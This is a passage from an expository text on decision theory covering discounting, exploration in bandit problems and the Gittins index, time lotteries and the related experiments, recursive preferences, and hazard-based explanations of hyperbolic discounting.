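The agents' weights on dates have hardly mattered so far, but they matter a great deal in rare situations, because a discounter multiplies a small probability by a small weight. The figures below show the most each agent would pay today to remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 10,000.

| Agent | Loss one step away | Loss 50 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted | 10 | 10 |
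| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 9 | 0.05 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 5 | 0.20 |

If protection against the distant loss costs 1 and can be bought only today, only the undiscounted maximiser buys it. The exponential discounter judges the probability correctly but declines because it discounts the loss so heavily that even a certain loss of 10,000 would count as only about 52 at that distance.

Suppose instead that protection goes on sale at step 49 for a price of 7. The exponential discounter plans to buy it and does, since at step 49 it discounts the risk to 9, which is still more than the price. The hyperbolic discounter also plans to buy it, because today it discounts the price to 7/50 = 0.14 and the risk to 10/51 = 0.20. But at step 49 it counts the price in full and discounts the risk to 5, so it doesn't buy it.

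If an exponential discounter faces the same one-in-a-thousand risk of loss at every step from the next one onwards, it values the total expected loss at 10 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 90. It would therefore give up far more for permanent protection than for protection against the loss at any single step. Discounting makes an agent neglect distant disasters, whether or not they are rare.

Discounting also reduces the number of histories an agent has to consider. With two actions and two observations, there are 16,384 possible histories over the effective horizon of seven steps at γ = 0.5 (for ε = 1%), and about 3 × 10^26 over the 44 steps at γ = 0.9. So even a moderately patient agent can't examine every history one by one.

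### When something new is worth trying

Some situations are rare only because the agent never chooses to enter them. Suppose an agent has a known option that gives a reward of s at every step. It has never tried a second option, which either always gives a reward of 1, with probability p, or always gives nothing, and a single trial would reveal which.

Staying with the known option is worth s/(1 − γ). If the agent tries the new one, it gets 1 for ever with probability p. Otherwise it gets nothing at this step and returns to s at the next. The trial is therefore worth

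p/(1 − γ) + (1 − p) × γs/(1 − γ).

This is at least as much as s/(1 − γ) when

s ≤ p/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

With p = 0.1, the limits are:

| Discount factor | Highest known payment at which a trial is worthwhile | Undiscounted steps with the same limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 100 |

An agent that cared only about the next payment would stop at 0.1. The last column gives the number of steps an undiscounted maximiser would need ahead of it to be as willing to experiment as the exponential discounter, which is always 1/(1 − γ). But the undiscounted maximiser becomes less willing to experiment as its last step approaches, while the discounter stays as willing as it was at the start.

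If the known option gives a reward of 0.6 per step and γ is 0.9, staying is worth 6 and trying the other option is worth 5.86. The agent therefore stays, learns nothing new, and makes the same choice at every later step. There is a 10% chance that it is giving up 0.4 per step forever. It never gets evidence that could change its mind, like the agent with the two bills, but unlike that agent it has reasonable beliefs about what it is missing. It stays because the chance of a higher reward doesn't make up for the reward it would probably lose by trying.

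A naive hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 also never finds out what the new option pays, although it always plans to try it. Its discount weights have an infinite total, so it always ranks trying the new option at some point above never trying it. But trying lowers its expected payment now and raises it only later, so it puts off the trial. With a known payment of 0.6, the plan it ranks highest is to try the new option 12 steps from now, and at the next step it again plans to wait 12 steps.

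### The Gittins index

Most options don't reveal everything in one trial, and an agent may have several to choose from. Researchers call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after the slot machine. Comparing every possible sequence of trials quickly becomes unmanageable. In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins found that an exponential discounter can give each option a single number, now known as its Gittins index, and always pick the option with the highest. Makowski, Piotrowski and Cieśliński (2026), in *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit with a Continuous Payoff*, explain the index in two equivalent ways. It is the charge per play at which the agent would be indifferent between playing the option and walking away. It is also the best discounted average reward the agent can get from the option by choosing when to stop:

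index = the highest value of E[discounted rewards until stopping]/E[discounted number of plays until stopping].

The best rule for the untried option above is to stop after one play if it pays nothing and otherwise to continue for ever. With p = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the expected discounted reward is 0.1 × 10 = 1. The expected discounted number of plays is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. The index is 1/1.9 = 0.53, the same as the limit in the table. The option's average payment is only 0.1, and the rest of the index comes from the agent's freedom to stop if the option pays nothing. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) states that an agent choosing between one sure option and one uncertain one should experiment if the index exceeds the sure payment and avoid the uncertain option if the index is lower.

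The index depends on exponential discounting because of how the weights behave when the agent swaps the order of two tasks. Suppose task A takes a steps and has a discounted reward of R when the agent starts immediately, and task B takes b steps and has a discounted reward of Q. Doing A first is worth R + γ^a Q, and doing B first is worth Q + γ^b R. So A should come first if

R/(1 − γ^a) > Q/(1 − γ^b).

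Each side involves only one of the tasks, so each task can have its own score. This works under exponential discounting because a delay multiplies all the rewards within a task by the same factor. Under hyperbolic discounting, a delay also changes the relative weights of the rewards within a task, which no fixed score can represent.

*Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) gives an example of the index rule failing near a deadline. An undiscounted agent has two plays left. It expects the first option to pay zero on average but is very unsure of this, and it is less unsure about the second option. A version of the index adapted to deadlines selects the second option if its expected payment is above about 0.08, while the best policy selects it only above about 0.12. In the paper's simulations with two options and short horizons, however,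 the two methods behaved almost identically.

As stated in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index* (Banks and Sundaram, 1994), the theorem also assumes independent options and an endless future. It doesn't cover options that change while the agent isn't playing them, which *The Gittins Index* (2025) lists among the harder problems that it doesn't survey.

### Settling for the worse option

Michael Rothschild's *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974) applies these ideas to a shop that doesn't know how many customers will buy at each price. It shows that a seller who chooses from a finite set of prices and discounts future profits may settle permanently on a price that isn't the best, even if the seller experiments optimally.

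A small example shows how this happens. A known option pays 0.5 at every step. A new option pays 1 or 0 each time, and the chance of a 1 is either 0.7 or 0.3, with both equally likely at first. The agent plays the new option until its failures outnumber its successes by some margin, then returns to the known option for good. The best margin depends on γ:

| Discount factor | Margin at which the agent gives up | Chance of giving up on a good option |
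|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 4 | 3.4% |
| 0.999 | 7 | 0.3% |

The last column is (3/7)^m for a margin of m. More patient agents make the mistake less often, but the chance is above zero for every γ below 1. In the long run, the only error that lasts is giving up on a good option, because the agent then sees no more results from it and has no reason to return. If the agent keeps playing a bad option, further failures will eventually correct it.

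An agent can also stop learning without giving up. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) studies a seller who can charge any price within a range. In one example, the chance of a sale at price x is either 1.4 − 0.9x or 0.8 − 0.3x. Both formulas give 0.5 at a price of 1, so sales at that price don't help the seller tell which formula is right. A seller who gives the second formula a probability of 2/3, and wants the highest expected revenue from the next customer, will charge exactly 1. The seller then learns nothing, stays at 1 and earns 0.5 per customer on average. The best price would earn 0.54 under the first formula and 0.53 under the second.

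That seller looks only one customer ahead. But according to Harrison and colleagues, Andrew McLennan found in 1984 that a seller who maximises discounted profit over an endless future can also get stuck at such a price. They stress that discounting is crucial to his result. To keep the short-sighted seller from getting stuck, they modify its rule so that it avoids uninformative prices. Its total expected shortfall, compared with a seller who knows the true formula, then stays below a fixed limit however many customers arrive.

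Easley and Kiefer (1988) show in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* that, under general conditions, a discounting agent's beliefs settle down, though not always on the truth, and that in some cases complete learning is the best policy. Aghion, Bolton and colleagues (1991) find in *Optimal Learning by Experimentation* that local features of the payoffs, such as their smoothness, are crucial to whether the agent ends up with the highest payoff.

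If there is always more to learn, even an agent that discounts may never reach a good time to stop learning. *Exploration Unbound* (2024) describes an agent that guesses the digits of a hidden number and can always improve a policy by finding more digits before it starts collecting rewards. Suppose each new digit doubles the agent's reward per step, and the agent earns nothing while guessing wrongly among ten possibilities. With γ = 0.9, looking for the next digit multiplies the expected value by 1.3, however many digits the agent already knows. With γ = 0.5, it multiplies the expected value by 0.4, so the agent stops looking. The agent with γ = 0.9 is in the same position as the undiscounted maximiser with its growing reward.

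### Exploring without discounting

An agent that maximises its average reward over an endless future has a much stronger reason to experiment. In the one-trial example, a single step without reward doesn't affect the average. Trying the new option raises the expected average from s to p + (1 − p)s, so the agent should try it for any s below 1 and any p above zero.

With noisy options, the agent should never stop testing for good. It can limit its losses by testing less and less often, for example at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. By step 1,000 it has made 10 tests, and by step 1,000,000 it has made 20. The share of time it spends testing approaches zero, but the number of tests grows without limit, so it eventually learns which option is better. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) calls it a myth that the Gittins rule as such leads to incomplete learning.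 The rule leads to incomplete learning with discounting, but F. P. Kelly proved in 1981 that its undiscounted form leads to complete learning.

However, this agent has no reason to hurry, as Hutter's objection to average reward implies. A discounter with γ = 0.99 and a known reward of 0.6 tries the new option immediately, because each step of delay lowers the value of what it might find.

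## A prize that arrives on a random date

An agent that tries something new often can't tell how long it will wait for a result. Economists isolate this uncertainty with a time lottery, in which the prize is fixed and only its date is random. Suppose an agent can choose between a prize worth 1 unit of utility at step 2 and the same prize at either step 1 or step 3, with equal chance. The average wait is two steps either way. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.8 values the certain date at 0.8² = 0.640 and the random date at (0.8 + 0.512)/2 = 0.656, so it chooses the random date.

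The exponential discounter prefers the random date because each further step of delay lowers the prize's value by less than the one before. Waiting from step 1 to step 2 lowers it by 0.160, while waiting from step 2 to step 3 lowers it by only 0.128. The hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 also prefers the random date, which it values at 0.375, compared with 0.333 for the fixed date. The undiscounted maximiser is indifferent between the two.

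### Why discounters prefer the random date

For equal chances one step either side of date t, the advantage of the random date is

½(γ^(t−1) + γ^(t+1)) − γ^t = ½γ^(t−1)(1 − γ)²,

which is positive for any γ between 0 and 1. The general proof, for any random date T with average m, uses the fact that γ^t is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards:

1. Draw the straight line that touches the graph of γ^t at date m. The graph lies above this line everywhere else.
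2. At every possible date, γ^T is therefore at least as high as the line.
3. The average height of a straight line over the possible dates is its height at the average date, which here is γ^m.
4. So E[γ^T] is at least γ^m, and strictly more if the date is really uncertain.

This is a case of Jensen's inequality. The utility of the prize multiplies both sides equally, so the agent's attitude to gambles over money makes no difference, and even an agent that turns down every fair bet takes the random date. *Risk and Intertemporal Preferences over Time Lotteries* (2022) calls an agent that takes the random date risk seeking over time lotteries, and calls an agent risk averse over them if it always likes the average date at least as much as the random one.

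The proof uses only convexity, so it also covers hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic weights. It does not cover an agent with a fixed lifetime. An agent that ignores everything after step 10 would rather have the prize at step 10 for certain than at step 9 or 11 with equal chance. But DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues prove in their *Supplement to "Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience"* (2020) that no agent can always prefer the certain date if its weights are positive and keep falling for ever. For it to do so, each fall in the weights would have to be at least as large as the one before, and the weights would eventually drop below zero.

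The supplement also claims that such an agent can prefer the certain date at only finitely many points. Its proof shows only that the preference shrinks towards zero. As a counterexample, weights that start at 1 and fall by 0.1, 0.2, 0.05, 0.1, 0.025, 0.05 and so on favour the certain date at every second step for ever.

### What people choose

DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020) report in *Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience* that almost all the people they tested violated this prediction. An earlier version, *Time Lotteries* (2018), describes the experiment in detail. At the University of Pennsylvania, 197 subjects made five choices between two ways of receiving the same sum. Both options had the same average delay, but one had a more spread-out date. The first choice was between $20 in two weeks and $20 after either one week (75% chance) or five weeks (25% chance).

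At the end of the session, a die roll selected one of all the questions asked for payment and determined any random date. Subjects learned the date before they left, as the *Questionnaire and Instructions of the Experiments* (2020) had promised, so they didn't have to wait weeks to find out.

| | Delays up to 5 weeks (91 people) | Delays up to 12 weeks (105 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the certain date in the first question | 56% | 66% |
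| Chose the less random option at least three times out of five | 49% | 65% |
| Chose it all five times | 3% | 12% |
| Never chose it | 10% | 3% |

(The text of the earlier version gives the group sizes the other way round, but its percentages fit only these.)

Only 12 people always chose as a discounter should, but this is a demanding test, which someone tossing a coin for each answer would pass one time in 32. The stakes were also tiny. If a subject discounts by 1% a week and values each dollar equally, choosing the certain date in the first question costs them about 0.3 cents. At 10% a week, it costs 25 cents. The short-delay group's answers look much like coin tosses, so the evidence for a real aversion to random dates comes mostly from the long-delay group.

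Carelessness can't easily explain two other findings. The certain date was more popular when delays were longer, even though a discounter gains more from the random date in that case. People who disliked gambles over money also tended to dislike random dates, even though the utility of money cancels out when a discounter compares a random date with a certain one.

Violations of independence don't seem to be the cause either. About 40% of subjects came close to satisfying independence in separate questions about money, and in each group, more than 60% of these subjects chose the less random date in most questions.

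Other evidence is mixed. DeJarnette and colleagues cite a survey by Chesson and Viscusi in which about a third of business owners disliked random dates, and one by Onay and Öncüler in which most respondents did. They also cite research on foraging animals, which tend to prefer random dates. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) reports that 84.7% of subjects sometimes prefer the random date and sometimes avoid it. It also quotes a 2021 experiment by Ebert that found "substantial heterogeneity" in these preferences.

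People may also be comparing rates of gain. *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries* (2021) develops a theory of this kind, based on how fast wealth grows. If a new wait starts as soon as each prize arrives, both options bring one prize every two steps in the long run, so an agent comparing rates has no reason to prefer either.

### Bending discounted utility

Expected utility theory doesn't require an agent to average discounted utilities. The agent can first apply any increasing function φ to them, and value a lottery at

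E[φ(γ^t u(x))],

where u(x) is the utility of prize x. This leaves every choice between certain dated prizes unchanged. DeJarnette and colleagues show that the formula follows from independence, continuity and the usual axioms for exponential discounting without risk. Ordinary discounted utility needs a further assumption.

If φ is the logarithm, the agent becomes indifferent between the two dates, because

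log(γ^t u(x)) = t log γ + log u(x)

is a straight line in t. A function that bends more sharply than the logarithm, such as φ(v) = −1/v, makes the agent prefer the certain date. The table gives the immediate, certain utility that each agent likes as much as each option, with γ = 0.8:

| φ(v) | Step 2 for certain | Step 1 or 3 | An immediate gamble on 50 or 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0.640 | 0.656 | 100 |
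| log v | 0.640 | 0.640 | 86.6 |
| −1/v | 0.640 | 0.624 | 75 |

The function that makes the agent dislike random dates also makes it more averse to ordinary gambles, as the last column shows. This is a drawback of the solution, but an advantage if the model is meant to describe people, since the experiment found the two attitudes together.

With φ(v) = −1/v, the agent's utility for a prize x at date t is −1.25^t/u(x). In effect, it has a discount factor of 1.25 and a negative utility, −1/u(x), for every prize. It still prefers to receive prizes early, because delay makes that utility more negative.

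*Monotone additive statistics* covers agents whose attitude varies from one lottery to another. For example, an agent that violates independence could average the equivalent dates of the first and third agents in the table, which are steps 1.89 and 2.11 for the random date there. It would treat a 90% chance of step 1 and a 10% chance of step 11 as equivalent to step 2.57, later than the average of 2, and so avoid a small risk of a long delay. But it would treat a 10% chance of step 1 and a 90% chance of step 11 as equivalent to step 9.43, earlier than the average of 10.

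### Caring about when the news comes

An agent that maximises expected discounted utility uses one curve, u, for two purposes. The curve determines how much the agent dislikes risk and how much it dislikes uneven consumption over time. David Kreps and Evan Porteus introduced recursive preferences in 1978, and Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin used them in 1989 to separate the two attitudes. In their formula, the agent values its situation at step t in two stages:

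1. It reduces its uncertain value at the next step to an equivalent certain one: m = (E[V(t+1)^(1−α)])^(1/(1−α)).
2. It combines this with its present consumption c: V(t) = [(1 − γ)c^(1−s) + γm^(1−s)]^(1/(1−s)).

Here α measures aversion to risk and s measures aversion to uneven consumption (1/s is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution). Neither α nor s can be exactly 1 in this version. If α = s, the agent ranks lotteries as an expected discounted utility maximiser does.

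Suppose an agent consumes 1 unit at each of steps 0 and 1. A coin toss decides whether the agent will consume 1 or 3 units at every step from step 2 onwards. The agent can't change its consumption, but it can learn the result either just before step 1 or just before step 2. Take γ = 0.8, α = 2 and s = 0.

- **Late news:** At step 1 the agent faces values of 1 or 3, which it treats as 2/(1/1 + 1/3) = 1.5. Its value at step 1 is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.4, and at step 0 it is 0.2 + 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.320.
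- **Early news:** At step 1 the agent already knows the result, so its value is 1 or 0.2 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6. It treats these as 2/(1/1 + 1/2.6) = 1.444, which gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 1.444 = 1.356 at step 0.

The agent would give up 2.6% of its consumption at every step to hear the news one step sooner. Changing α and s changes this preference:

| α | s | Value with early news | Value with late news |
|---|---|---|---|
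| 2 | 0 | 1.356 | 1.320 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.271 | 1.271 |
| 0 | 2 | 1.410 | 1.471 |

In general, the agent prefers early news if α is larger than s and late news if α is smaller. Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) distinguish this preference from wanting to know one's income early in order to plan. To test for it, they offered people lotteries over a tedious task and time to watch YouTube, and varied when people learned the outcome.

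Recursive preferences can also make an agent prefer a certain date, but only for large prizes. If the agent with α = 2 and s = 0 consumes 1 unit per step and learns the date before step 1, it prefers the prize at step 2 only if the prize exceeds

1/(γ(1 − γ)),

which is 6.25 units at γ = 0.8 and about 101 at γ = 0.99. DeJarnette and colleagues prove that, whatever the values of α and s, a small enough prize makes such an agent choose the random date. The formula therefore doesn't explain choices about 20 dollars, unless people consider the 20 dollars separately from the rest of their spending.

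### Stochastic impatience

Consider two lotteries, each with equal chances:

- **A:** 100 dollars today or 20 dollars tomorrow
- **B:** 20 dollars today or 100 dollars tomorrow

DeJarnette and colleagues use "stochastic impatience" to mean a preference for pairing the larger prize with the earlier date. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.8 and one unit of utility per dollar has this preference, since it values A at 58 and B at 50.

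Within a broad class of models, an agent that prefers even one certain date to an equal chance of arriving earlier or later must violate stochastic impatience somewhere, provided the available prizes vary enough. A numerical case shows why. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.8 prefers 100 dollars at step 2 to 100 dollars at step 1 or 3. Offer it equal chances of:

- 100 dollars at step 1 or 80 dollars at step 2, which are worth 80 and 51.2
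- 80 dollars at step 1 or 100 dollars at step 2, which are both worth 64

The two values in the first pair are the same as those of 100 dollars at step 1 and 100 dollars at step 3. The second pair is as good as a certain 100 dollars at step 2. The agent must therefore choose the second pair, even though it puts the larger prize later.

The argument doesn't need full independence. The cautious agent from Allais's problem gives a 50% chance a weight of one third. If it also discounts with γ = 0.8, it values the certain date at 0.640 and the random date at 0.608, so it prefers the certain date. It passes the test with 100 and 20 dollars, where it values A at 44 and B at 40. It fails with 100 and 80 dollars, where it values the first pair at 60.8 and the second at 64.

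Dillenberger, Gottlieb and Ortoleva prove in *Stochastic impatience and the separation of time and risk preferences* (2025) that, under the Epstein–Zin formula, stochastic impatience holds only if α lies between 1 and s or equals s. Every application they know of sets α above both 1 and s. For example, Bansal and Yaron's model of share prices uses α = 10 and s = 0.67. Suppose one coin flip gives a permanent rise in consumption of either 20% from today or 10% from next year, and another gives a permanent rise of either 10% from today or 20% from next year. An agent with those values of α and s prefers the second coin flip.

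How much this matters depends on whether stochastic impatience is reasonable. Although it sounds like ordinary impatience, a cautious agent has some reason to avoid lottery A, which contains both the best outcome and the worst. Dillenberger and colleagues cite one experiment, by Lanier and colleagues, whose subjects tended to satisfy stochastic impatience. If people satisfy it and also dislike random dates, most of the usual models describe them incorrectly.

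An older model by Larry Selden allows both. The agent first replaces the uncertain reward at each date with an equivalent certain one, then discounts these certain rewards and adds them up, much as in the formula Strotz sketched in 1955. The argument above fails for this agent because replacing a prize in a lottery with an equally good prize at another date can change the lottery's value to the agent.

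But this can make the agent reject an improvement. Suppose Selden's agent treats a 50% chance of a prize of 1 as worth 0.25 for certain. With γ = 0.8, it values a prize that is equally likely to arrive at step 1 or step 3 at 0.25 × (0.8 + 0.512) = 0.328. It values a prize that is certain to arrive at step 3 at 0.512, so it would refuse a 50% chance of receiving the prize two steps earlier, even if the prize would otherwise still arrive at step 3. Milder risk aversion avoids this result, but the result is a serious objection to the model.

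### Which agents still maximise expected utility

| Model | Expected utility? | Can it prefer the certain date? | Stochastic impatience if it does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected discounted utility with convex weights | Yes | No | – |
| φ applied to discounted utility | Yes | Yes, if φ bends more than the logarithm | No |
| Weighted probabilities, as for the cautious agent | No | Yes | No |
| Epstein–Zin | Only among lotteries resolved at the same time | Yes, for large prizes | No |
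| Selden | Only among lotteries that pay on the same date | Yes | Yes |

The Epstein–Zin agent violates reduction, one of the three premises that together imply independence. It values early and late news differently, even though both lead to the same consumption with the same probabilities. It satisfies the other two premises, so it carries out its plans and can ignore the past.

*Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2026) shows that this trade-off is general. Standard models can't always combine time consistency, separate attitudes to time and risk, and indifference to when news arrives. The paper finds conditions under which all three hold for an investor deciding how much to consume and how to invest the rest. Realistic departures from those conditions can cause surprisingly little inconsistency.

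An agent that applies φ to its total discounted utility can also keep its plans if it counts past consumption in the total and keeps the weight of each date fixed. It then has one utility function over whole histories. If it leaves out past consumption and restarts the calculation at each step, it may change its mind.

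## A reward that may be lost before it arrives

Many delayed rewards never arrive, unlike the prize in a time lottery, which always does. A borrower may default, a friend may break a promise, or the agent may die first. An expected utility maximiser has to allow for such losses, and this alone can make it give later rewards less weight, even if it doesn't care when they come. Economists have derived both exponential and hyperbolic weights in this way. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent has any reason to discount once it has allowed for the risk.

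### Discounting without time preference

Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, describe a blackbird that waits for raspberries to ripen while a flock of crows may come and eat them first. Suppose that each day, if the crows haven't come yet, there is a 5% chance that they will. Berries that ripen in t days then survive with probability 0.95^t, so berries containing 100 calories have an expected value of 100 × 0.95^t calories. The bird chooses like an exponential discounter with γ = 0.95, although a calorie is worth as much to it next week as today.

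In continuous time, the hazard rate λ is the chance of loss per unit of time, given that no loss has happened yet. A constant hazard gives a reward due at time t the weight e^(−λt). The same weights apply to a stream of rewards, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. This holds whether one event would wipe out all the remaining rewards or each reward could be lost separately.

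The blackbird knows how often crows come. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, considers an agent that faces a constant hazard but doesn't know how high it is. To value a reward at delay t, this agent has to average e^(−λt) over all the hazards it thinks possible. Suppose its beliefs follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low hazards are likelier than high ones. (This describes the agent's beliefs about λ, not its discounting.) The density is (1/k)e^(−λ/k), and the average, with λ running from zero to infinity, is

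∫ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k)/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt).

This is exactly the hyperbolic weight. The weights flatten out because a reward with a high hazard will probably be gone within days, so one that lasts a month probably has a low hazard, and one more day adds little risk. With k = 0.25 a day, a reward has a 20% chance of being lost on the first day, but one that has lasted until day 30 has only a 3% chance of being lost on day 31. As *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out, Sozou's account leaves no role for dislike of waiting.

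### Why this agent keeps its plan

Suppose an agent with these beliefs can have 100 dollars on day 30 or 110 dollars on day 31, and a single event, such as the payer going bankrupt, would wipe out both payments. On day 0 its weights are those of the hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.25, so it values the payments at 11.8 and 12.6 and plans to wait. The hyperbolic discounter abandons this plan on day 30. Sozou's agent keeps it, because by then it has learned something about the hazard:

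1. With a hazard of λ, the payments had a probability of e^(−30λ) of lasting 30 days.
2. The agent's original density was proportional to e^(−4λ), since 1/k = 4. By Bayes's rule it multiplies this by e^(−30λ), which gives e^(−34λ).
3. Its beliefs therefore still follow an exponential distribution, but the mean has fallen from 0.25 to 1/34, or about 0.03 a day.
4. The payment now has a 34/35 chance of lasting one more day, so 110 dollars tomorrow are worth 106.9. The agent waits.

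The later payment is worth 1.069 times as much as the earlier one on both days. On day 0, the agent had already taken into account that its choice would matter only if the payments lasted until day 30.

If the agent could choose on day 0 between 100 dollars at once and 110 the next day, it would take the 100, because it would value the 110 at 88. It is therefore time-consistent but violates stationarity, like the agent whose rent was due. Sozou explains why an agent's answers to two problems can differ, but not why an agent would change its mind about a single problem as the date approaches. Dasgupta and Maskin note that people call both "hyperbolic discounting".

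Dasgupta and Maskin go further and say that Sozou's agent should become more determined to wait as time passes. But if one event threatens both payments, the ratio stays at 1.069 and the agent becomes no more determined. They would be right if each payment could disappear separately. The survival of both would then count as twice as much evidence, so the estimated hazard would fall to 1/64 and the agent would value the 110 dollars at 108.3 dollars on day 30.

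Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proves that an agent updating its beliefs by Bayes's rule is time-consistent exactly when its pure time preference, if it has any, is exponential. This holds however the hazard changes over time. As with the person who lived to 70, survival rescales all the remaining probabilities by the same factor, so only the pure time preference can make the agent inconsistent, and Strotz's argument applies to that preference.

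In one of Halevy's examples, a promise is either good or worthless. Suppose 30% are worthless. Money in hand then has a weight of 1 and promised money a weight of 0.7, whatever the delay. These are quasi-hyperbolic weights with β = 0.7 and δ = 1. The agent takes 100 dollars today over a promise of 110 tomorrow, but prefers a promise of 110 on day 31 to one of 100 on day 30. If the payer turns up on day 30 with the money, the agent concludes that the promise was good and waits for the 110.

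The table shows what four agents do on day 30 if the payments are still on offer. On day 0, all of them planned to wait.

| Agent's view of the risk | Value on day 30 of 110 dollars tomorrow | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Known risk of 5% a day | 104.5 | Wait |
| Unknown hazard, mean 0.25 a day, learns from survival | 106.9 | Wait |
| 30% of promises are worthless, learns from survival | 110 | Wait |
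| Unknown hazard, mean 0.25 a day, ignores survival | 88 | Take the 100 |

The last agent behaves like the hyperbolic discounter. If its weights come only from risk, it changes its mind because it fails to use thirty days of evidence.

Experiments give some support to the idea that people discount because they doubt promises. Halevy cites Alvin Mahrer, who found in 1956 that children chose delayed rewards more often after they came to trust the person making the promise more. The risk of death is a less likely explanation for falling impatience, because that risk rises with age after about 14. Halevy suggests that people who don't know how frail they are may become more optimistic as they survive, and that this could outweigh ageing. In his model, the hazard is a person's unknown frailty multiplied by e^(bt). If beliefs about frailty start as an exponential distribution, learning outweighs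 ageing only if the initial expected hazard exceeds b. Adult death rates double roughly every eight years, which makes b about 0.09 a year. The person would have to begin adult life expecting a 9% annual risk of death, which is far too high. Much more spread-out beliefs would loosen this condition, but the risk of a broken promise fits the model better.

### What brings the reversal back

An agent that is unsure of its discount rate, rather than its hazard, may change its mind. Halevy notes this about a model by the economist Martin Weitzman, which averages over possible discount rates as Sozou averages over hazards. On day 0, the two averages discount rewards in the same way. But a reward's surviving for 30 days is no evidence about how much one ought to care about the future, so the agent has no reason to revise its weights and applies them again from day 30, as the couple with different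 discount factors did.

Dasgupta and Maskin change a different assumption, that a reward can only arrive on its due date. Suppose the blackbird can watch one of two bushes. The raspberries contain 100 calories and will probably ripen on day 10. The blackberries contain 110 and will probably ripen on day 15. Either fruit might ripen early, with a chance of 5% for each day before its due date, as judged at the start. The bird also faces a constant hazard of 0.05 a day from crows. If neither fruit has ripened and no crows have come, these are their expected values:

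| Day | Raspberries | Blackberries | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.7 | 71.0 | Blackberries |
| 2 | 73.9 | 74.4 | Blackberries |
| 3 | 76.2 | 76.1 | Raspberries, narrowly |
| 5 | 81.4 | 79.9 | Raspberries |

As time passes, both due dates come closer, which raises both values. But each day without ripe fruit leaves less chance of early ripening. The blackberries lose more value from this because they contain more calories. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that, under these assumptions, the preference can switch only once and only towards the earlier reward.

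The result depends on how likely each reward is to arrive early. If only the raspberries could ripen early during some period, the absence of ripe fruit in that period would lower the value of the raspberries but not the blackberries. The bird could then switch the other way.

This reversal is compatible with time consistency. The bird could plan on day 0 to watch the blackberries and turn to the raspberries on day 3 if nothing had happened. It would gain by switching and wouldn't give up anything for a device to prevent the switch.

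Something similar may happen in the well-known experiments where a child can have a larger treat by waiting for an adult to return. Callender points out that the adult doesn't say how long this will take. He cites Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable, who argue that giving up is often rational in these conditions. Sozou's calculation shows how it could be. If the child doesn't know how quickly the adult tends to return, each minute alone is evidence that the adult is slow. The expected wait therefore grows, and it may become rational to give up even if it was rational to start waiting.

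Dasgupta and Maskin add an evolutionary story to explain real inconsistency. An animal can see how large a reward is and roughly when it is due, but not how likely it is to come early. Its evolved urges therefore suit the average case. In a laboratory where food never comes early, the same urges make it switch when it would do better not to.

They apply this to experiments that Howard Rachlin, Leonard Green and George Ainslie ran in the 1970s. Pigeons pecked one of two keys to choose between a small portion of food soon and a larger one later, and could switch afterwards. A third key removed the chance to switch. Few pigeons used this key often at first. Most of those that later used it regularly had often switched from the larger portion to the smaller.

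These results fit the theory, but they would also fit a pigeon with hyperbolic weights that slowly learned to predict its own behaviour. A better test would measure how often food comes early in a species' natural surroundings, which Dasgupta and Maskin recommend studying directly.

Reversals can also return if the agent doesn't maximise expected utility. The cautious agent changed its mind about the 100 dollars because it gave extra weight to certainty. Epper and Fehr-Duda show in *Risk in Time* that, with probability weights of this kind, a greater risk of loss makes discounting depart further from the exponential.

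### Jevons's two factors

In 1871 the economist William Stanley Jevons separated the two reasons for giving a later pleasure less weight. Callender describes his rule for spreading a good over several periods, which is to make the product

v × p × q

equal in all of them. Here v is the marginal utility of the good, p is the probability of getting to enjoy it, and q is the fraction of its value that remains because it lies in the future.

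Suppose someone has a cake with an 80% chance of still being edible tomorrow, and their utility for each day's cake is the logarithm of the amount they eat. If q is 0.5 for tomorrow, they should eat 71% of the cake today. If q is 1, they should eat 56%. Jevons thought that a person of perfect good sense would always have a q of 1. They would still eat more today than tomorrow, but only because the cake might spoil.

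An expected utility maximiser must weight a later reward by p, the probability that it arrives. The theory doesn't restrict q, the discount for delay itself, which an agent can treat as part of its utility function. The total weight on the later reward is p times q, so an observer who sees only choices made on one day can't work out p and q separately.

Webb (2026) generalises this point in *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility*, showing that discounting has the same mathematical form as expected utility, with dates in place of uncertain events. An agent that discounts a stream of outcomes values it as if someone were going to pick a date at random, using the discount weights as probabilities, and give the agent whatever the stream provides on that date.

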